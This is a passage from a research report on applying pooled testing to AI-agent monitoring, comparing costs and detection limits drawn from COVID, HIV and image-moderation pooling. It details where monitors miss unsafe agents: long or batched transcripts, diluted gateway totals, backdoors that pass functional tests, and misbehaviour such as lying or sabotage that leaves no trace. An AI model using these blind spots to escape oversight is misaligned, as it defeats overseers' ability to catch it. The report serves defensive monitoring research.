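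Some P-BEST laboratories instead sorted samples by risk and pooled only the low-risk ones, such as those from nursing homes that tested everyone twice a week. This lowered the prevalence among pooled samples by about two to four percentage points.

Some laboratories stopped pooling while it still saved many tests. In Israeli schools, nursing homes and airports, staff took two swabs from each person, put one in a shared tube of 5 to 25 swabs, and kept the other in case the shared tube tested positive. Zismanov and colleagues found that laboratories effectively stopped using the shared tubes once more than 1% of people were infected. At that prevalence, the two-stage formula still gives a saving of about 75% or more for pools of these sizes. The laboratories stopped because finding and retesting so many individual samples took too much work.

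Zismanov and colleagues take this as evidence that two-stage pooling is impractical at higher prevalence. But their paper lists a company, Poold Diagnostics, among its affiliations, and the Jerusalem hospital had saved 58% of its tests with two-stage pooling at a prevalence of 5.8%. The hospital had robots to mix the samples and software to track them, which probably explains much of the difference.

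The Omicron variant ended the use of P-BEST in January 2022. Israel began offering PCR tests only to people who had symptoms and a positive rapid test. More than 60% of the PCR tests then came back positive, about twice the level at which two-stage pooling stops saving tests, and the laboratories returned to testing each sample individually.

Pooling can also lose its advantage when individual tests improve. By 2016, a new individual test could detect HIV antibodies and part of the virus at the same time. In a study of 86,836 patients, it detected 82% of the acute infections that pooled testing found (HealthDay, 2016). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended the individual test even though it was less sensitive. According to MDedge, it was faster and probably cost-effective.

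### Why pooling suits these tests

A PCR test uses the same chemicals and machine time whether the tube contains material from one person or from eighty. Mutesa and colleagues put the price of a COVID-19 test at $30 to $50, while taking a swab needs no expensive chemicals or equipment. Preparing the pools takes work, since a full hypercube for 81 people requires 405 transfers of liquid, but robots can do it. One robot could prepare more than 5,000 samples a day for P-BEST.

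PCR also compensates for much of the dilution. A sample that needs 25 cycles on its own needs about 32 in a pool of 100, still well within a 40-cycle limit. Clean samples dilute the virus but contain nothing for the reaction to copy, so they rarely cause false positives. The two false positives among North Carolina's 109,250 people are a rate of about 0.002%, compared with 5% for the AI auditors in Hall and Thompson's tests.

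Finally, a sample does not change in response to being tested, so the virus will still be there when the laboratory retests it, unless the sample has deteriorated in storage. A mutation in the part of the viral genome that a test targets can cause false negatives. Singh and colleagues checked for this when a new variant spread in South Africa and saw no apparent loss of sensitivity. A mutation that made the virus undetectable would affect individual tests too, and a laboratory could respond by targeting a different gene.

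## What a pooled test of AI agents could be, and what it would cost

A developer can't mix agents the way a laboratory mixes samples in one tube, so the developer has to run a pooled test on something else. There are at least four candidates.

| Pooled test | What it examines | What grows with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | The full transcripts of several agents, which a monitor reads in a single prompt | All of the reading |
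| Merged representations | One set of numbers, which a neural network makes by combining its internal representations of several transcripts | The first part of the network's computation |
| Joint product | Something the agents made or used together, such as a program they all worked on | Often very little |
| Gateway records | Totals at a point that all the agents' traffic passes through | Almost nothing |

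### Several transcripts in one prompt

The most obvious pooled test is to put several transcripts into one prompt (batching) and ask the monitor whether any of them shows misbehaviour. The prompt includes each transcript word for word, so a careful monitor should return a positive result even if only one agent is unsafe. A negative result is less trustworthy, because a model's verdict on one item can depend on the others in the prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that regrouping ambiguous items changed 11–22% of small models' decisions.

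Cost is the bigger problem. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) divides the cost of a batch into a fixed part for the shared instructions and a separate part for each item. Batching spreads the fixed part over more items but doesn't change the separate part.

The following calculation, which is original to this report, extends this cost model to two-stage pooling and assumes that tests make no errors. Suppose a check costs *a* for the instructions plus *b* for each transcript.

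1. Checking one agent on its own costs a + b.
2. Checking a pool of g agents costs a + gb, which is a/g + b per agent.
3. If the pool tests positive, the monitor checks every member again, at a cost of a + b each. If P is the probability that a pool tests positive, this adds P(a + b) per agent on average.

The total cost per agent is therefore

a/g + b + P(a + b).

Compared with individual checks, the share saved is

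(1 − 1/g) × a/(a + b) − P.

The share of cost saved by pooling can never exceed a/(a + b), the fixed share of the cost of a single check. Nearly all the cost of a PCR test is fixed, so the limit is close to 100% and hardly matters. When a monitor reads transcripts, the limit depends on their length.

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each transcript takes 100,000. The fixed share is 2,000/102,000, so pooling saves at most 2%, however rare unsafe agents are. It saves nothing at all once prevalence is above about 0.5%, because the follow-up checks then cost more than the shared instructions save. (When the fixed share is small, the cutoff is roughly a quarter of it.)

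If the monitor instead reads only a 50-token message from each agent, with the same 2,000-token instructions, the fixed share is 2,000/2,050, or about 98%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, pools of 99 then save 96% of the tokens. Even at a prevalence of 1%, pools of ten save 78%.

Agents' transcripts are usually much closer to the first case. In the training data for *TrajLong* (2026), transcripts of agents writing code average about 83,000 tokens, and those of agents searching for information average about 66,000. The 1,170 transcripts in *IdeaTrail* (2026), which show agents developing research ideas, average about 79,000 tokens of text. Many of the transcripts in METR's investigation were far longer.

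The monitor's written answer also costs money. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens. If a pool needs only one answer, that answer is part of the fixed cost, but it raises the limit only slightly. In *AgentPProf* (2026), a model that divided agents' records into meaningful stages read an average of 29,754 tokens per record and wrote 573. At a price ratio of five to one, output is about 9% of the cost.

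### Cached instructions

Even without pools, prompt caching lets a developer avoid paying full price repeatedly for the same instructions. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for these reused tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 2.5% on Fable 5.2 and 10% on most other models.

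At 5% of the ordinary price, the 2,000 tokens of instructions cost as much as 100 ordinary tokens. The maximum saving from pooling then falls from 2% to 0.1% for the long transcripts, and from 98% to 67% for the short messages. The table gives the cost per agent, in ordinary input tokens, at a prevalence of 0.01% with the best pool size. It leaves out the cost of the monitor's answers and the small cost of filling the cache.

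| Design | 100,000-token transcripts | 50-token messages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual checks, full price for instructions | 102,000 | 2,050 |
| Pools, full price for instructions | 100,286 | 90 |
| Individual checks, cached instructions | 100,100 | 150 |
| Pools, cached instructions | 100,063 | 52 |

Checking long transcripts individually with cached instructions costs less than pooling them without caching. Xie and Alanwar derive a similar rule for batching. If cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, checking items one at a time with cached instructions costs less than checking them in uncached batches of fewer than 1/c items. If c is 5%, the batches must have fewer than 20 items. They also note that commercial providers cache only instructions above a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. A developer who runs the monitor on its own computers can cache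 instructions of any length at almost no cost.

Other ways to cut the bill would save much more than pooling. Reading a million of the long transcripts individually with Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens, would cost $204,000. Pooling would save about $3,400, and caching about $3,800. Anthropic halves the price for requests that can wait, which would save $102,000 without putting two transcripts in the same prompt. *AgentPProf* gave the model a compact outline of each record and only selected results in full, which reduced its token use by 20%. A similar reduction here would save about $40,000.

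Prompt length also limits the size of a pool. Anthropic's larger current models accept at most a million tokens per prompt, which leaves room for only nine of the 100,000-token transcripts. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, costs five times as much per token when a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens. Checking three 40,000-token transcripts with 2,000 tokens of instructions would therefore cost about 1.3 cents if Haiku read them one at a time and 6.1 cents if it read them together.

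### One answer for the pool wastes information

Two-stage pooling uses batching inefficiently, even when batching saves money. The developer pays for the monitor to read every transcript in the pool, including the information that would show which agent is unsafe. If the monitor then answers only yes or no, the developer has to pay for it to read the whole pool again after a positive result.

The developer could instead ask the monitor to list any transcripts that look suspicious. The monitor's answer for a clean pool would still be very short. After a positive result, the developer rechecks only the listed transcripts. For the short messages without caching, this reduces token use from 90 per agent to about 70.

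A single yes or no might still be useful if the monitor can detect that something is wrong but can't reliably identify which transcript is responsible. Otherwise the list is better. Two-stage pooling is worthwhile only if the pooled test doesn't require reading every transcript in full.

### Merged representations

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, use this structure to test several images at once:

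1. The early layers process each image separately.
2. The network combines the resulting numbers into one set, for example by taking the largest value at each position.
3. The remaining layers process the combined set once and predict whether any of the images is one that the screening is looking for.

If the early layers do a fraction t of the computation in an individual check, the first stage of testing in pools of g images takes t + (1 − t)/g times as much computation per image as an individual check. Liang and Zou combined the images after the first fifth of the layers. If all layers need the same amount of computation, a pool of 16 would need 25% as much per image as individual checks. Larger pools could not reduce this below 20%, because the early layers still have to process every image.

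The method of combining the members' values affects whether one unsafe agent turns the pool's result positive. Averaging divides that agent's contribution by the size of the pool. Taking the largest value at each position can preserve a strong signal, but a harmless member may have a larger value at the same position and hide it. A negative result is therefore evidence that the pool is safe only to the extent that tests on known examples have shown that the signal survives combining.

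Text is harder to combine than images because a model must turn words into numbers before they can be averaged, whereas photographs can be averaged directly. *RevMUX* (2024) describes several systems that train one extra layer to merge a group of texts into a single representation and another to separate the results. In *MIMONets* (2023), the version built on a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, handles only two to four inputs at once. Pools of four would cut the computation to roughly a quarter at best.

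The developer also needs access to the monitor's internals and labelled examples to train it on. Liang and Zou trained their network on equal numbers of groups with and without the images they were looking for. A developer screening for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour has no such examples.

If the developer runs the agents' own model, it can check each agent with a probe, a small classifier that reads the representations the model has already computed. Each check takes very little extra computation, so where a probe works, merging the representations of several agents to test them together would save almost nothing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that performed better than language-model monitors at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, although these probes looked for harmful requests from users, not misbehaviour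 by agents.

### Work that agents produce together

Agents that work on the same project form a natural pool. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reports that hundreds of agents can work together on a single codebase for weeks. If fifty agents write a program together, a developer can run one set of tests on the finished program without reading any of their transcripts.

Software companies already test human programmers' changes this way. Testing 50 changes together saves 49 runs if they all need the same tests and the batch passes (Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby, 2023, *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing*). Ericsson, which tests software for mobile-phone base stations, has a strong reason to batch its tests because its test machines are few and extremely expensive. Using past test results from Ericsson and Chrome, Fallahzadeh and colleagues calculated that one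 batching method could reduce total testing time by up to 99%.

That calculation assumes that a batch fails a test exactly when at least one of its changes would have failed alone. Real programs do not always behave like this. Two harmless changes can conflict and fail the test together, and one change can hide a fault in another. With agents, a later agent might overwrite an unsafe agent's harmful code, and the finished program would then pass.

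Bad software changes can be rare enough to justify testing changes in large batches. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026), in *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, studied changes that made the Firefox browser perform worse. At most about 1% of changes did so, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, commonly tests between a handful and several dozen changes together. In simulations, testing the riskiest changes sooner and in smaller batches reduced the number of tests by 32%. That would save Mozilla about $491,000 of the $1.56 million it spends on this testing each year.

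Finding which member of a failed pool caused the failure can be slow. SAP tests each day's changes to HANA, its database system, in batches that average about 18 changes. Repeated halving would take four or five steps to find one bad change in such a batch, and each step can take hours. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) describes a tool that instead ranks the changes using the failed tests and the code's history. In 23 real failures, it ranked the bad change first 43% of the time and in the top five 87% of the time. A developer could similarly rank agents using records of which agent wrote which lines, and then read only a few transcripts.

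Testing a joint product can also screen members whose individual work is confidential. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) puts the participants into overlapping groups. The central server sees only each group's combined model, tests it for signs of sabotage and uses a decoder to infer which participants are responsible. This works because the server can add up the models from any group of participants. But a developer can't always build a working program from an arbitrary subset of agents' changes, because some changes depend on others.

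Because the test doesn't involve reading the transcripts, it covers only faults that show up in the product. A hidden back door may pass every functional test. An agent that stole a password while writing excellent code would also pass, so a negative result rules out certain faults in the program but doesn't show that the agents are safe.

### Records at a shared gateway

Many agents reach the internet, or a company's internal tools, through a shared gateway. A developer can examine totals there, such as how much data a group of agents sent out or how many requests it made to each website. Adding an agent to the pool takes almost no extra resources.

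Health officials do something similar when they look for a virus in the wastewater of a whole building. Rondeau, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Building-Level Detection Threshold of SARS-CoV-2 in Wastewater*, monitored two dormitories with 138 and 188 students at Barnard College in New York. The students also took individual tests twice a week, so the researchers could check how often the wastewater tests missed an infection. The wastewater tests detected the virus in only two of the eleven instances when one student was infected, but in all three instances when two students were infected at the same time. Nine of the 64 negative wastewater results came from a dormitory with an infected student.

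Syracuse University had better results. *High Sensitivity and Specificity of Dormitory-Level Wastewater Surveillance for COVID-19* (Godinez, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reports a sensitivity of 95% for cases diagnosed on the day of the sample. But the university told students to get tested when the virus appeared in their dormitory's wastewater, which probably made the method look more sensitive than it was. The test also had a false-positive rate of 40%, perhaps partly because people continue to shed the virus after they recover.

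A developer can use gateway totals to spot a single request to an address that harmless agents never contact, however many agents are in the pool. It is much harder to spot an agent that merely does more of something ordinary.

Suppose the amount of data each agent sends per day has a standard deviation of 10 megabytes, and an unsafe agent sends an extra 100 megabytes. Tested alone, the unsafe agent would be ten standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation of a pool's total grows with the square root of the pool's size, so in a pool of 100 the extra data is only one standard deviation. If the variation is roughly normally distributed and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, it would detect the unsafe agent about 94% of the time in a pool of ten but only 26% of the time in a pool of 100.

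Pooling is also unnecessary if the gateway records which agent made each request, because a computer can then count each agent's requests separately with little extra computation. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection takes this approach, according to *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). A lightweight statistical scan of all the traffic picks out unusual sessions, and a language model examines only those. Pooled totals are more useful when agents share an account or the system keeps no individual records.

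Gateway records contain no trace of misbehaviour that never reaches the gateway, such as lying to a user or sabotaging a file in the agent's own workspace. A negative result therefore rules out only misbehaviour that would have left a trace in those records, just as a negative test of a joint product rules out only what would have left a trace in the product.

### Human review and live trials

Human review can cost more than machine reading. Suppose a security specialist needs two hours to understand a project and then six minutes to review each agent's contribution. Understanding the project would take 95% of the time needed to review one agent alone, so it makes sense to review all of the project's agents together. The specialist should still record a verdict on each agent, for the same reason that a monitor should list the suspicious transcripts.

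If people investigate only alarms, the developer should concentrate on reducing false alarms. A second automated check does this with or without pooling. Pooling can create more work for people, since an alarm about a pool leaves them with many agents to investigate. Mozilla's performance tests produce thousands of alerts a year, and Sayedsalehi and colleagues note that staff have to investigate each one and may need extra test runs to find the change responsible.

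Pooling is easier to justify when the test is an expensive live trial. For example, a developer might leave a fake password in a simulated company network and watch whether any agent uses it. Suppose each trial costs $1,000 to prepare and supervise, plus $10 to run each agent. The $10 figure is realistic for coding work, because *TraceLab* (2026) found that a coding agent's session costs $9.70 on average, although the median is 61 cents. Testing agents separately would cost $1,010 per agent. If 0.1% of agents were unsafe, two-stage pooling in pools of 32 would cost about $73 per agent, or 93% less.

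This assumes that agents behave the same way in a group as they do alone. One agent might remove the password before another finds it, or persuade others to use it. Also, a trial can only rule out behaviour that the agents had a chance to show.

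## Experiments with pooled checks by neural networks and language models

Most experiments in which a neural network checks a whole pool at once use photographs, because social media companies have to find a few forbidden pictures among millions of harmless ones and because photographs are easier to merge than text. Experiments with language models have mostly tested two slightly different tasks, judging many short texts in one prompt and looking for one dangerous action in a very long transcript.

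### Merging photographs

Liang and Zou searched nearly 49,000 photographs for about 50 that showed firearms, a prevalence of 0.1%. They retrained a standard image-recognition network to detect whether a pool contained at least one firearm, and tried three ways of merging the photographs. Pixel averaging blends the photographs before the network processes them. A single merge combines the network's outputs for each photograph after the first fifth of the layers, keeping the largest value at each position. A tree merge combines the photographs in pairs, runs a few more layers on each pair, combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one set of numbers is left.

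The table shows their results for two-stage pooling. The share of clean pools that tested positive can be calculated from the number of follow-up tests each design needed.

| Merging method | Pool size | Firearm images found | Clean pools that tested positive | Computation compared with individual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Pixel averaging | 2 | 92% | 6% | 56% |
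| Pixel averaging | 4 | 64% | 13% | 39% |
| Single merge | 4 | 100% | 1% | 43% |
| Single merge | 8 | 100% | 4% | 36% |
| Single merge | 16 | 100% | 11% | 40% |
| Tree merge | 8 | 100% | 6% | 32% |
| Tree merge | 16 | 100% | 25% | 46% |

When the pixels of four photographs were averaged, the network missed more than a third of the firearms, presumably because each photograph supplied only a quarter of the blended image. When the photographs were merged after the early layers, it missed none, but false alarms became more common as pools grew. If each harmless photograph were as unlikely to trigger a false alarm in a pool as it is alone, a clean pool of 16 would test positive about 3% of the time. Instead, the rate was 11% for the single merge and 25% for the tree merge. Clean samples rarely cause false positives in PCR, but harmless photographs contain many shapes, which can apparently resemble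 a gun when several photographs are merged.

These false alarms limit the useful pool size. With tree-merged pools of 16, the pooled tests took about 20% of the computation of individual testing, but following up the positive pools took another 26%. Liang and Zou cut the total to 26%, the lowest figure in their experiments, by splitting each positive pool into smaller pools before testing individual photographs. This method still found every firearm. It also reduced the false-positive rate from 0.18% to 0.02%, or from roughly 90 harmless photographs to 10, because a harmless photograph had to test positive several times before the system flagged it.

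Fifty firearms are too few to establish that merging misses nothing. A method that misses 5% of firearms would still find all 50 about 8% of the time. Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, also point out that Liang and Zou tested each firearm only once. Liang and Zou's experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the same photograph would be missed among different neighbours.

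### Counting firearms in overlapping pools

Ghosh and Rajwade had earlier worked on Tapestry, the compressed-sensing method for COVID-19 tests. With Saxena, they built a similar system for photographs, which handles 100 at a time:

1. The network runs its first three stages on each photograph separately and stores the results.
2. It merges the stored results into 50 overlapping pools of eight. Each photograph belongs to four pools, and no two photographs share more than one.
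3. It runs its last two stages once for each pool and estimates how many of the eight photographs show a firearm.
4. A decoder uses the 50 counts to infer which photographs those are. One version is LASSO with every entry kept between 0 and 1, and another allows only the values 0 and 1.

Liang and Zou had also tried a one-round design, but their network repeated its early layers for every pool, so they put each photograph in only two pools. This took 61% of the computation of individual testing. Ghosh and colleagues stored the results of the early layers, which let them put each photograph in four pools with about the same amount of computation.

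They tested the system at nine prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. They cite reports that 0.03% to 0.14% of images on Facebook and 6% on Reddit are objectionable, so the range includes Reddit's rate but only the upper part of Facebook's. Each test set contained a million photographs, drawn repeatedly from 931 pictures of firearms and 48,800 other pictures, so many of the firearm pictures appeared in a large number of different pools. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment with pictures of knives.

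The network's counts were usually right or off by one, and about 2% of clean pools tested positive. At low prevalence, the most common serious error was missing the only firearm in a pool. COMP and two-stage pooling then cleared the photograph permanently, but the compressed-sensing decoders could still identify it from its other three pools, so they found considerably more of the firearms. At high prevalence, COMP flagged many harmless photographs whose pools all contained a firearm. The counts prevented most of these errors, since a pool with a count of two usually led to only two flagged photographs.

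The extra accuracy took extra computation when firearms were rare. The table gives the time one graphics card needed for a million photographs.

| Prevalence | Individual tests | Two-stage pooling, pools of eight | Overlapping pools with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 minutes | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1% | 98 minutes | 39 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5% | 98 minutes | 57 minutes | 50 minutes |
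| 10% | 98 minutes | 72 minutes | 50 minutes |

The overlapping design became faster than two-stage pooling only at a prevalence of about 4%. A developer looking for very rare unsafe agents would therefore choose a system like this for its resistance to missed pools rather than its speed.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared pooling with a simpler way to save computation, shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its pixels and testing it alone. This raised more false alarms than their pooled method. Combining the two methods saves more computation but loses some sensitivity.

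In a smaller check, they made 100 pools that each contained a single photograph showing two guns, and the network correctly counted one photograph in 97 of them. They suspect that it was using the unnatural edges that merging creates between firearms from different photographs. If so, its success depends partly on a feature of merged images that merged text may lack, which is a reason for caution about applying the method elsewhere.

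### Unfamiliar kinds of image

A network that has learned to recognise firearms is little use to a moderator who doesn't know what the forbidden pictures will show. Ghosh and colleagues therefore adapted their method to find anything off-topic, such as a picture of something else on a forum about cars:

1. They trained the network to count off-topic photographs in a pool, using off-topic subjects that they already had examples of.
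2. They ran it on 18,750 pools that contained only cars and recorded the numbers in its second-to-last layer.
3. They fitted a statistical model to those numbers, to describe what a normal pool looks like.
4. For each new pool, they calculated how improbable its numbers were under the model. They converted this score into a count by comparing it with the scores of pools whose contents they knew.
5. A decoder then identified the off-topic photographs, as before.

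The off-topic photographs in the final test came from 179 kinds of subject that the network had not seen in training. The pooled method remained competitive with individual testing. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it processed 100,000 photographs in 302 seconds, compared with 431 seconds for individual testing and 254 for two-stage pooling. But the scores were less reliable than the firearm counts. About 11% of clean pools tested positive, compared with 2% before, and the system often miscounted when a pool contained two or more off-topic photographs.

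This approach partly overcomes the problem that a developer has no examples of an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, because the network needed examples of things that didn't belong, but not of the particular things it later had to find. Applying it to agents would be harder because cars look much more alike than harmless agents' work does. An unusual but legitimate task would make an agent an outlier, and the network might miss an unsafe agent that did mostly ordinary work.

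### Short texts in one prompt

Experiments with language models have mostly used batching, in which the model gives a separate verdict on each item in the prompt, whereas a pooled test would give one verdict for the whole prompt. Batching experiments are still informative about pooling because both methods depend on the model judging one item accurately when the prompt contains many others.

The most favourable results come from Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They gave eight commercial models 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000, and asked for judgements that human experts had already made, such as whether a tweet was relevant. For six of the eight models, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points between single tweets and batches of 100, while the cost fell by about 84%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost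 more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets in a prompt. However, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at batches of 250 and above, and many of their answers were in a form that the researchers' software could not read.

The saving was so large because a tweet is much shorter than the instructions and worked examples that go with it, which is not true of most agents' transcripts. The tweets were also a poor test of searching for rare items, since 59% of those in the relevance task were relevant. On that task, the closest to a safe-or-unsafe decision, most models scored five to nine points lower with 1,000 tweets per prompt.

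A second finding by Pipal and colleagues may be more useful for long transcripts. They asked the models to judge each tweet on several questions at once, and with ten questions, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one question. If each question needs 2,000 tokens of instructions, checking a 100,000-token transcript for ten kinds of misbehaviour in one reading would take about 88% fewer tokens than ten separate readings. This method pools the questions but keeps the agents separate, so it saves tokens on long transcripts, where putting several agents in one prompt does not. It may not work as well on transcripts as on tweets.

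Other experiments found lower limits on batch size. Xu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with up to 64 items per prompt. With fewer than about 16 items, accuracy at sorting news stories by topic was stable or fell only slightly. On mathematics problems, accuracy began to fall at about eight items and had dropped drastically by 64. The drop was largest for the smallest model, which produced so much repetitive or malformed text that its costs rose. Deciding whether an agent cheated is probably more like solving mathematics problems than sorting news stories.

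Averages can also hide failures on particular tasks. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran five models on 34 political-science tasks with ten items per prompt. Each model's average score changed by only −0.025 to +0.010 on a 0-to-1 scale. Yet 72% of Gemma 4 26B's answers were unusable on one task, and Qwen3-30B-A3B failed on 51% of items in another. In a separate check, the much stronger GPT-5.5 failed on 68% of items in that second task.

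*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when GPT-3.5, a much older model, sorted survey responses into topics. The model gave no prediction for 2.9% of responses in batches of 10 and 41.5% in batches of 50. Its accuracy score stayed at 82% or 83% throughout, presumably because the score left out responses with no prediction.

A model trained on single items can fail when given just two at once. Miao and Jin (2025), in *An Investigation on Group Query Hallucination Attacks*, fine-tuned several older models on single multiple-choice questions and then gave them two questions together. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B, chose the same option every time on medical questions, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 33%. A developer who has trained a monitor on individual transcripts would therefore need to retrain it, or at least retest it, before giving it pools.

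The developer can easily detect missing or malformed answers and run those items again individually, though this loses some of the saving from pooling. A verdict that changes without a visible error is harder to deal with.

### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the batch

Xie and Alanwar tested whether models judge an item differently depending on which other items are in the batch. Five models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, rated 2,000 social-media comments for harm, graded 2,000 student answers and guessed the star ratings of 2,000 reviews. Each model judged every item alone and in several random batches of 25.

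For example, Qwen3-4B marked one student's answer correct with 97% confidence when it graded the answer alone. It marked the same answer partially correct in two of the random batches and correct in a third.

On harm and grading, regrouping items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, while rewording the instructions or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. Larger models were less affected, but regrouping still changed 6% to 15% of decisions among four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

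A standard accuracy check would have missed most of the effect of batching. Xie and Alanwar measured overall accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by only −0.033 to +0.010 compared with judging items alone. The models were wrong on 20% to 38% of items even without batching, and batching mostly exchanged one set of errors for another. That might do little harm to an estimate of prevalence, but it matters a great deal to a developer who has to decide which agents to stop.

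Batching also changed how often some models flagged comments as harmful. Gemma-4 rated 49% of the comments as harmful when it read them one at a time, but 31% when it read them in batches. Similarly, if a developer set a monitor's threshold on individual transcripts and then switched to batches, the monitor could miss more unsafe transcripts.

The obvious remedies were expensive and only partly successful:

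- With five items per prompt instead of 25, 9% to 16% of decisions still differed from the ones the model made on single items.
- Judging each batch in nine different orders and taking a majority vote left 52% to 60% of the changes, at nine times the cost.
- Taking the majority over fifteen different batches still gave a different answer from single-item judging for 8% to 18% of items.

For some models, the majority verdict from the batches agreed with human judges more often than the single-item verdict did. But Xie and Alanwar still recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the instructions to recover most of the cost.

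Clear cases were much more stable. The models were very good at guessing star ratings, and regrouping changed only 3% to 4% of their decisions about whether a review was positive. An agent that broke into another company's server would probably look unsafe in any batch, while one that took a questionable shortcut might look unsafe only in some. But if batching turned even 1% of safe verdicts into unsafe ones, it would add about 10,000 false alarms per million agents.

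It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a single verdict for a whole pool. Xie and Alanwar found that the model's verdict on an item depends partly on the texts of the other items and partly on the verdicts it has already written for earlier items. Replacing the other texts changed 9% to 26% of decisions, and replacing the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23%. A yes-or-no pooled test involves no earlier verdicts, so it would avoid the second effect but not the first.

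Searching for studies to include in a literature review is closer to screening for rare agents, because most of the candidates are irrelevant. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared batches with individual processing in five such reviews. In one review, batching moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", but only 29 of them were relevant. The review's overall score still rose from 0.37 to 0.46, because the measure gives extra weight to finding relevant studies. In a first-stage test, finding 29 more relevant studies could justify 72 more false alarms. But the change in score ranged from −0.101 to +0.096 across the five reviews, so a developer could not know in advance whether batching would help.

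### Long transcripts

The closest experiment to a pooled test of agents is in *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026), though it was not about pooling. The paper studied monitors that read coding agents' transcripts, which often exceed 500,000 tokens. Martin and Roger took transcripts in which an agent does something subtly dangerous and combined them with harmless activity from other sessions. A monitor then gave one yes-or-no answer for the whole text. A monitor checking a pool that contained one unsafe agent would have almost exactly the same task.

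The monitors were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions adjusted to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts. When the dangerous actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the monitors missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. In one of the hardest conditions, a model that answered without extended reasoning caught about 5% of the dangerous actions.

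Coding transcripts average about 83,000 tokens, so ten harmless agents would add roughly 800,000 tokens to a pool. If the same multiples applied, a monitor that misses 2% of unsafe agents when it reads transcripts individually would miss 4% to 60% of them in such a pool. Pooling would save the developer at most about 2% of the tokens, which is far too small a saving to justify the extra misses unless newer monitors lose much less accuracy.

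Martin and Roger found several partial remedies. More reasoning usually helped, and so did regularly reminding the monitor what to look for, though reminders worked better for obvious attacks than for subtle ones. Checking a transcript repeatedly as it grew also caught more attacks, but it multiplies the amount of text the monitor has to read. Fine-tuning a monitor on artificial examples helped only modestly, though they think better training could do more.

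Long inputs can cause false alarms as well. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that, in a simulated bank-transfer task, standard monitors rated harmless transcripts as more suspicious than malicious ones once the text exceeded 30,000 tokens. The proposed remedy first extracts the relevant facts from the transcript, then judges only those facts. This restored a clear difference in suspicion between malicious and harmless transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. A developer could pool the extracted facts from many agents into one short prompt, but a model would already have read every transcript in full.

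A monitor's performance on short transcripts is a poor guide to its performance on long ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. A developer would have to test each monitor on transcripts of the length it will read in use.

A monitor may also be bad at identifying which part of a long input caused a problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models looked for the first mistake in a single agent's failed run. On software-engineering tasks, they identified the right step in only 7% to 27% of runs. Finding one suspicious transcript in a pool of nine should be easier than finding one step among many, and the test involved ordinary mistakes, not misbehaviour.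 Still, the result is a reason to test the monitor's list of suspects before relying on it.

The image experiments show that a neural network can check 8 or 16 photographs together for a familiar kind of object, with large savings and few misses. Batching works for many short texts when the judgement is clear and the developer has tested the particular model and task. None of this research measured how accurately a monitor judges a pool of complete transcripts from separate agents. Martin and Roger did not divide the harmless material in their experiment into labelled transcripts, and clear boundaries between agents might help, as the reminders did. Developers have since replaced all three models that Martin and Roger tested.

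A direct test would be fairly easy. A developer could place each of the 103 natural examples of reward hacking in METR's MALT dataset among one, three and then seven harmless transcripts, ask the monitor whether anything in the pool was wrong, and compare the results with those for single transcripts. If the true sensitivity were 90%, the standard error at each pool size would be about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect losses as large as most of those Martin and Roger found, but not to rule out a small loss. The developer would also need pools made up entirely of harmless transcripts, because false alarms can increase even when the network misses nothing, as happened with the photographs.

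## How rare unsafe agents are, and whether they cluster

Even an accurate pooled test saves few tests if unsafe agents are common, so a developer needs at least a rough estimate of prevalence before choosing a design. Researchers have begun to publish rates of misbehaviour in real transcripts. These rates differ more than tenfold, depending on what they counted and whose agents they studied.

### Rates in real transcripts

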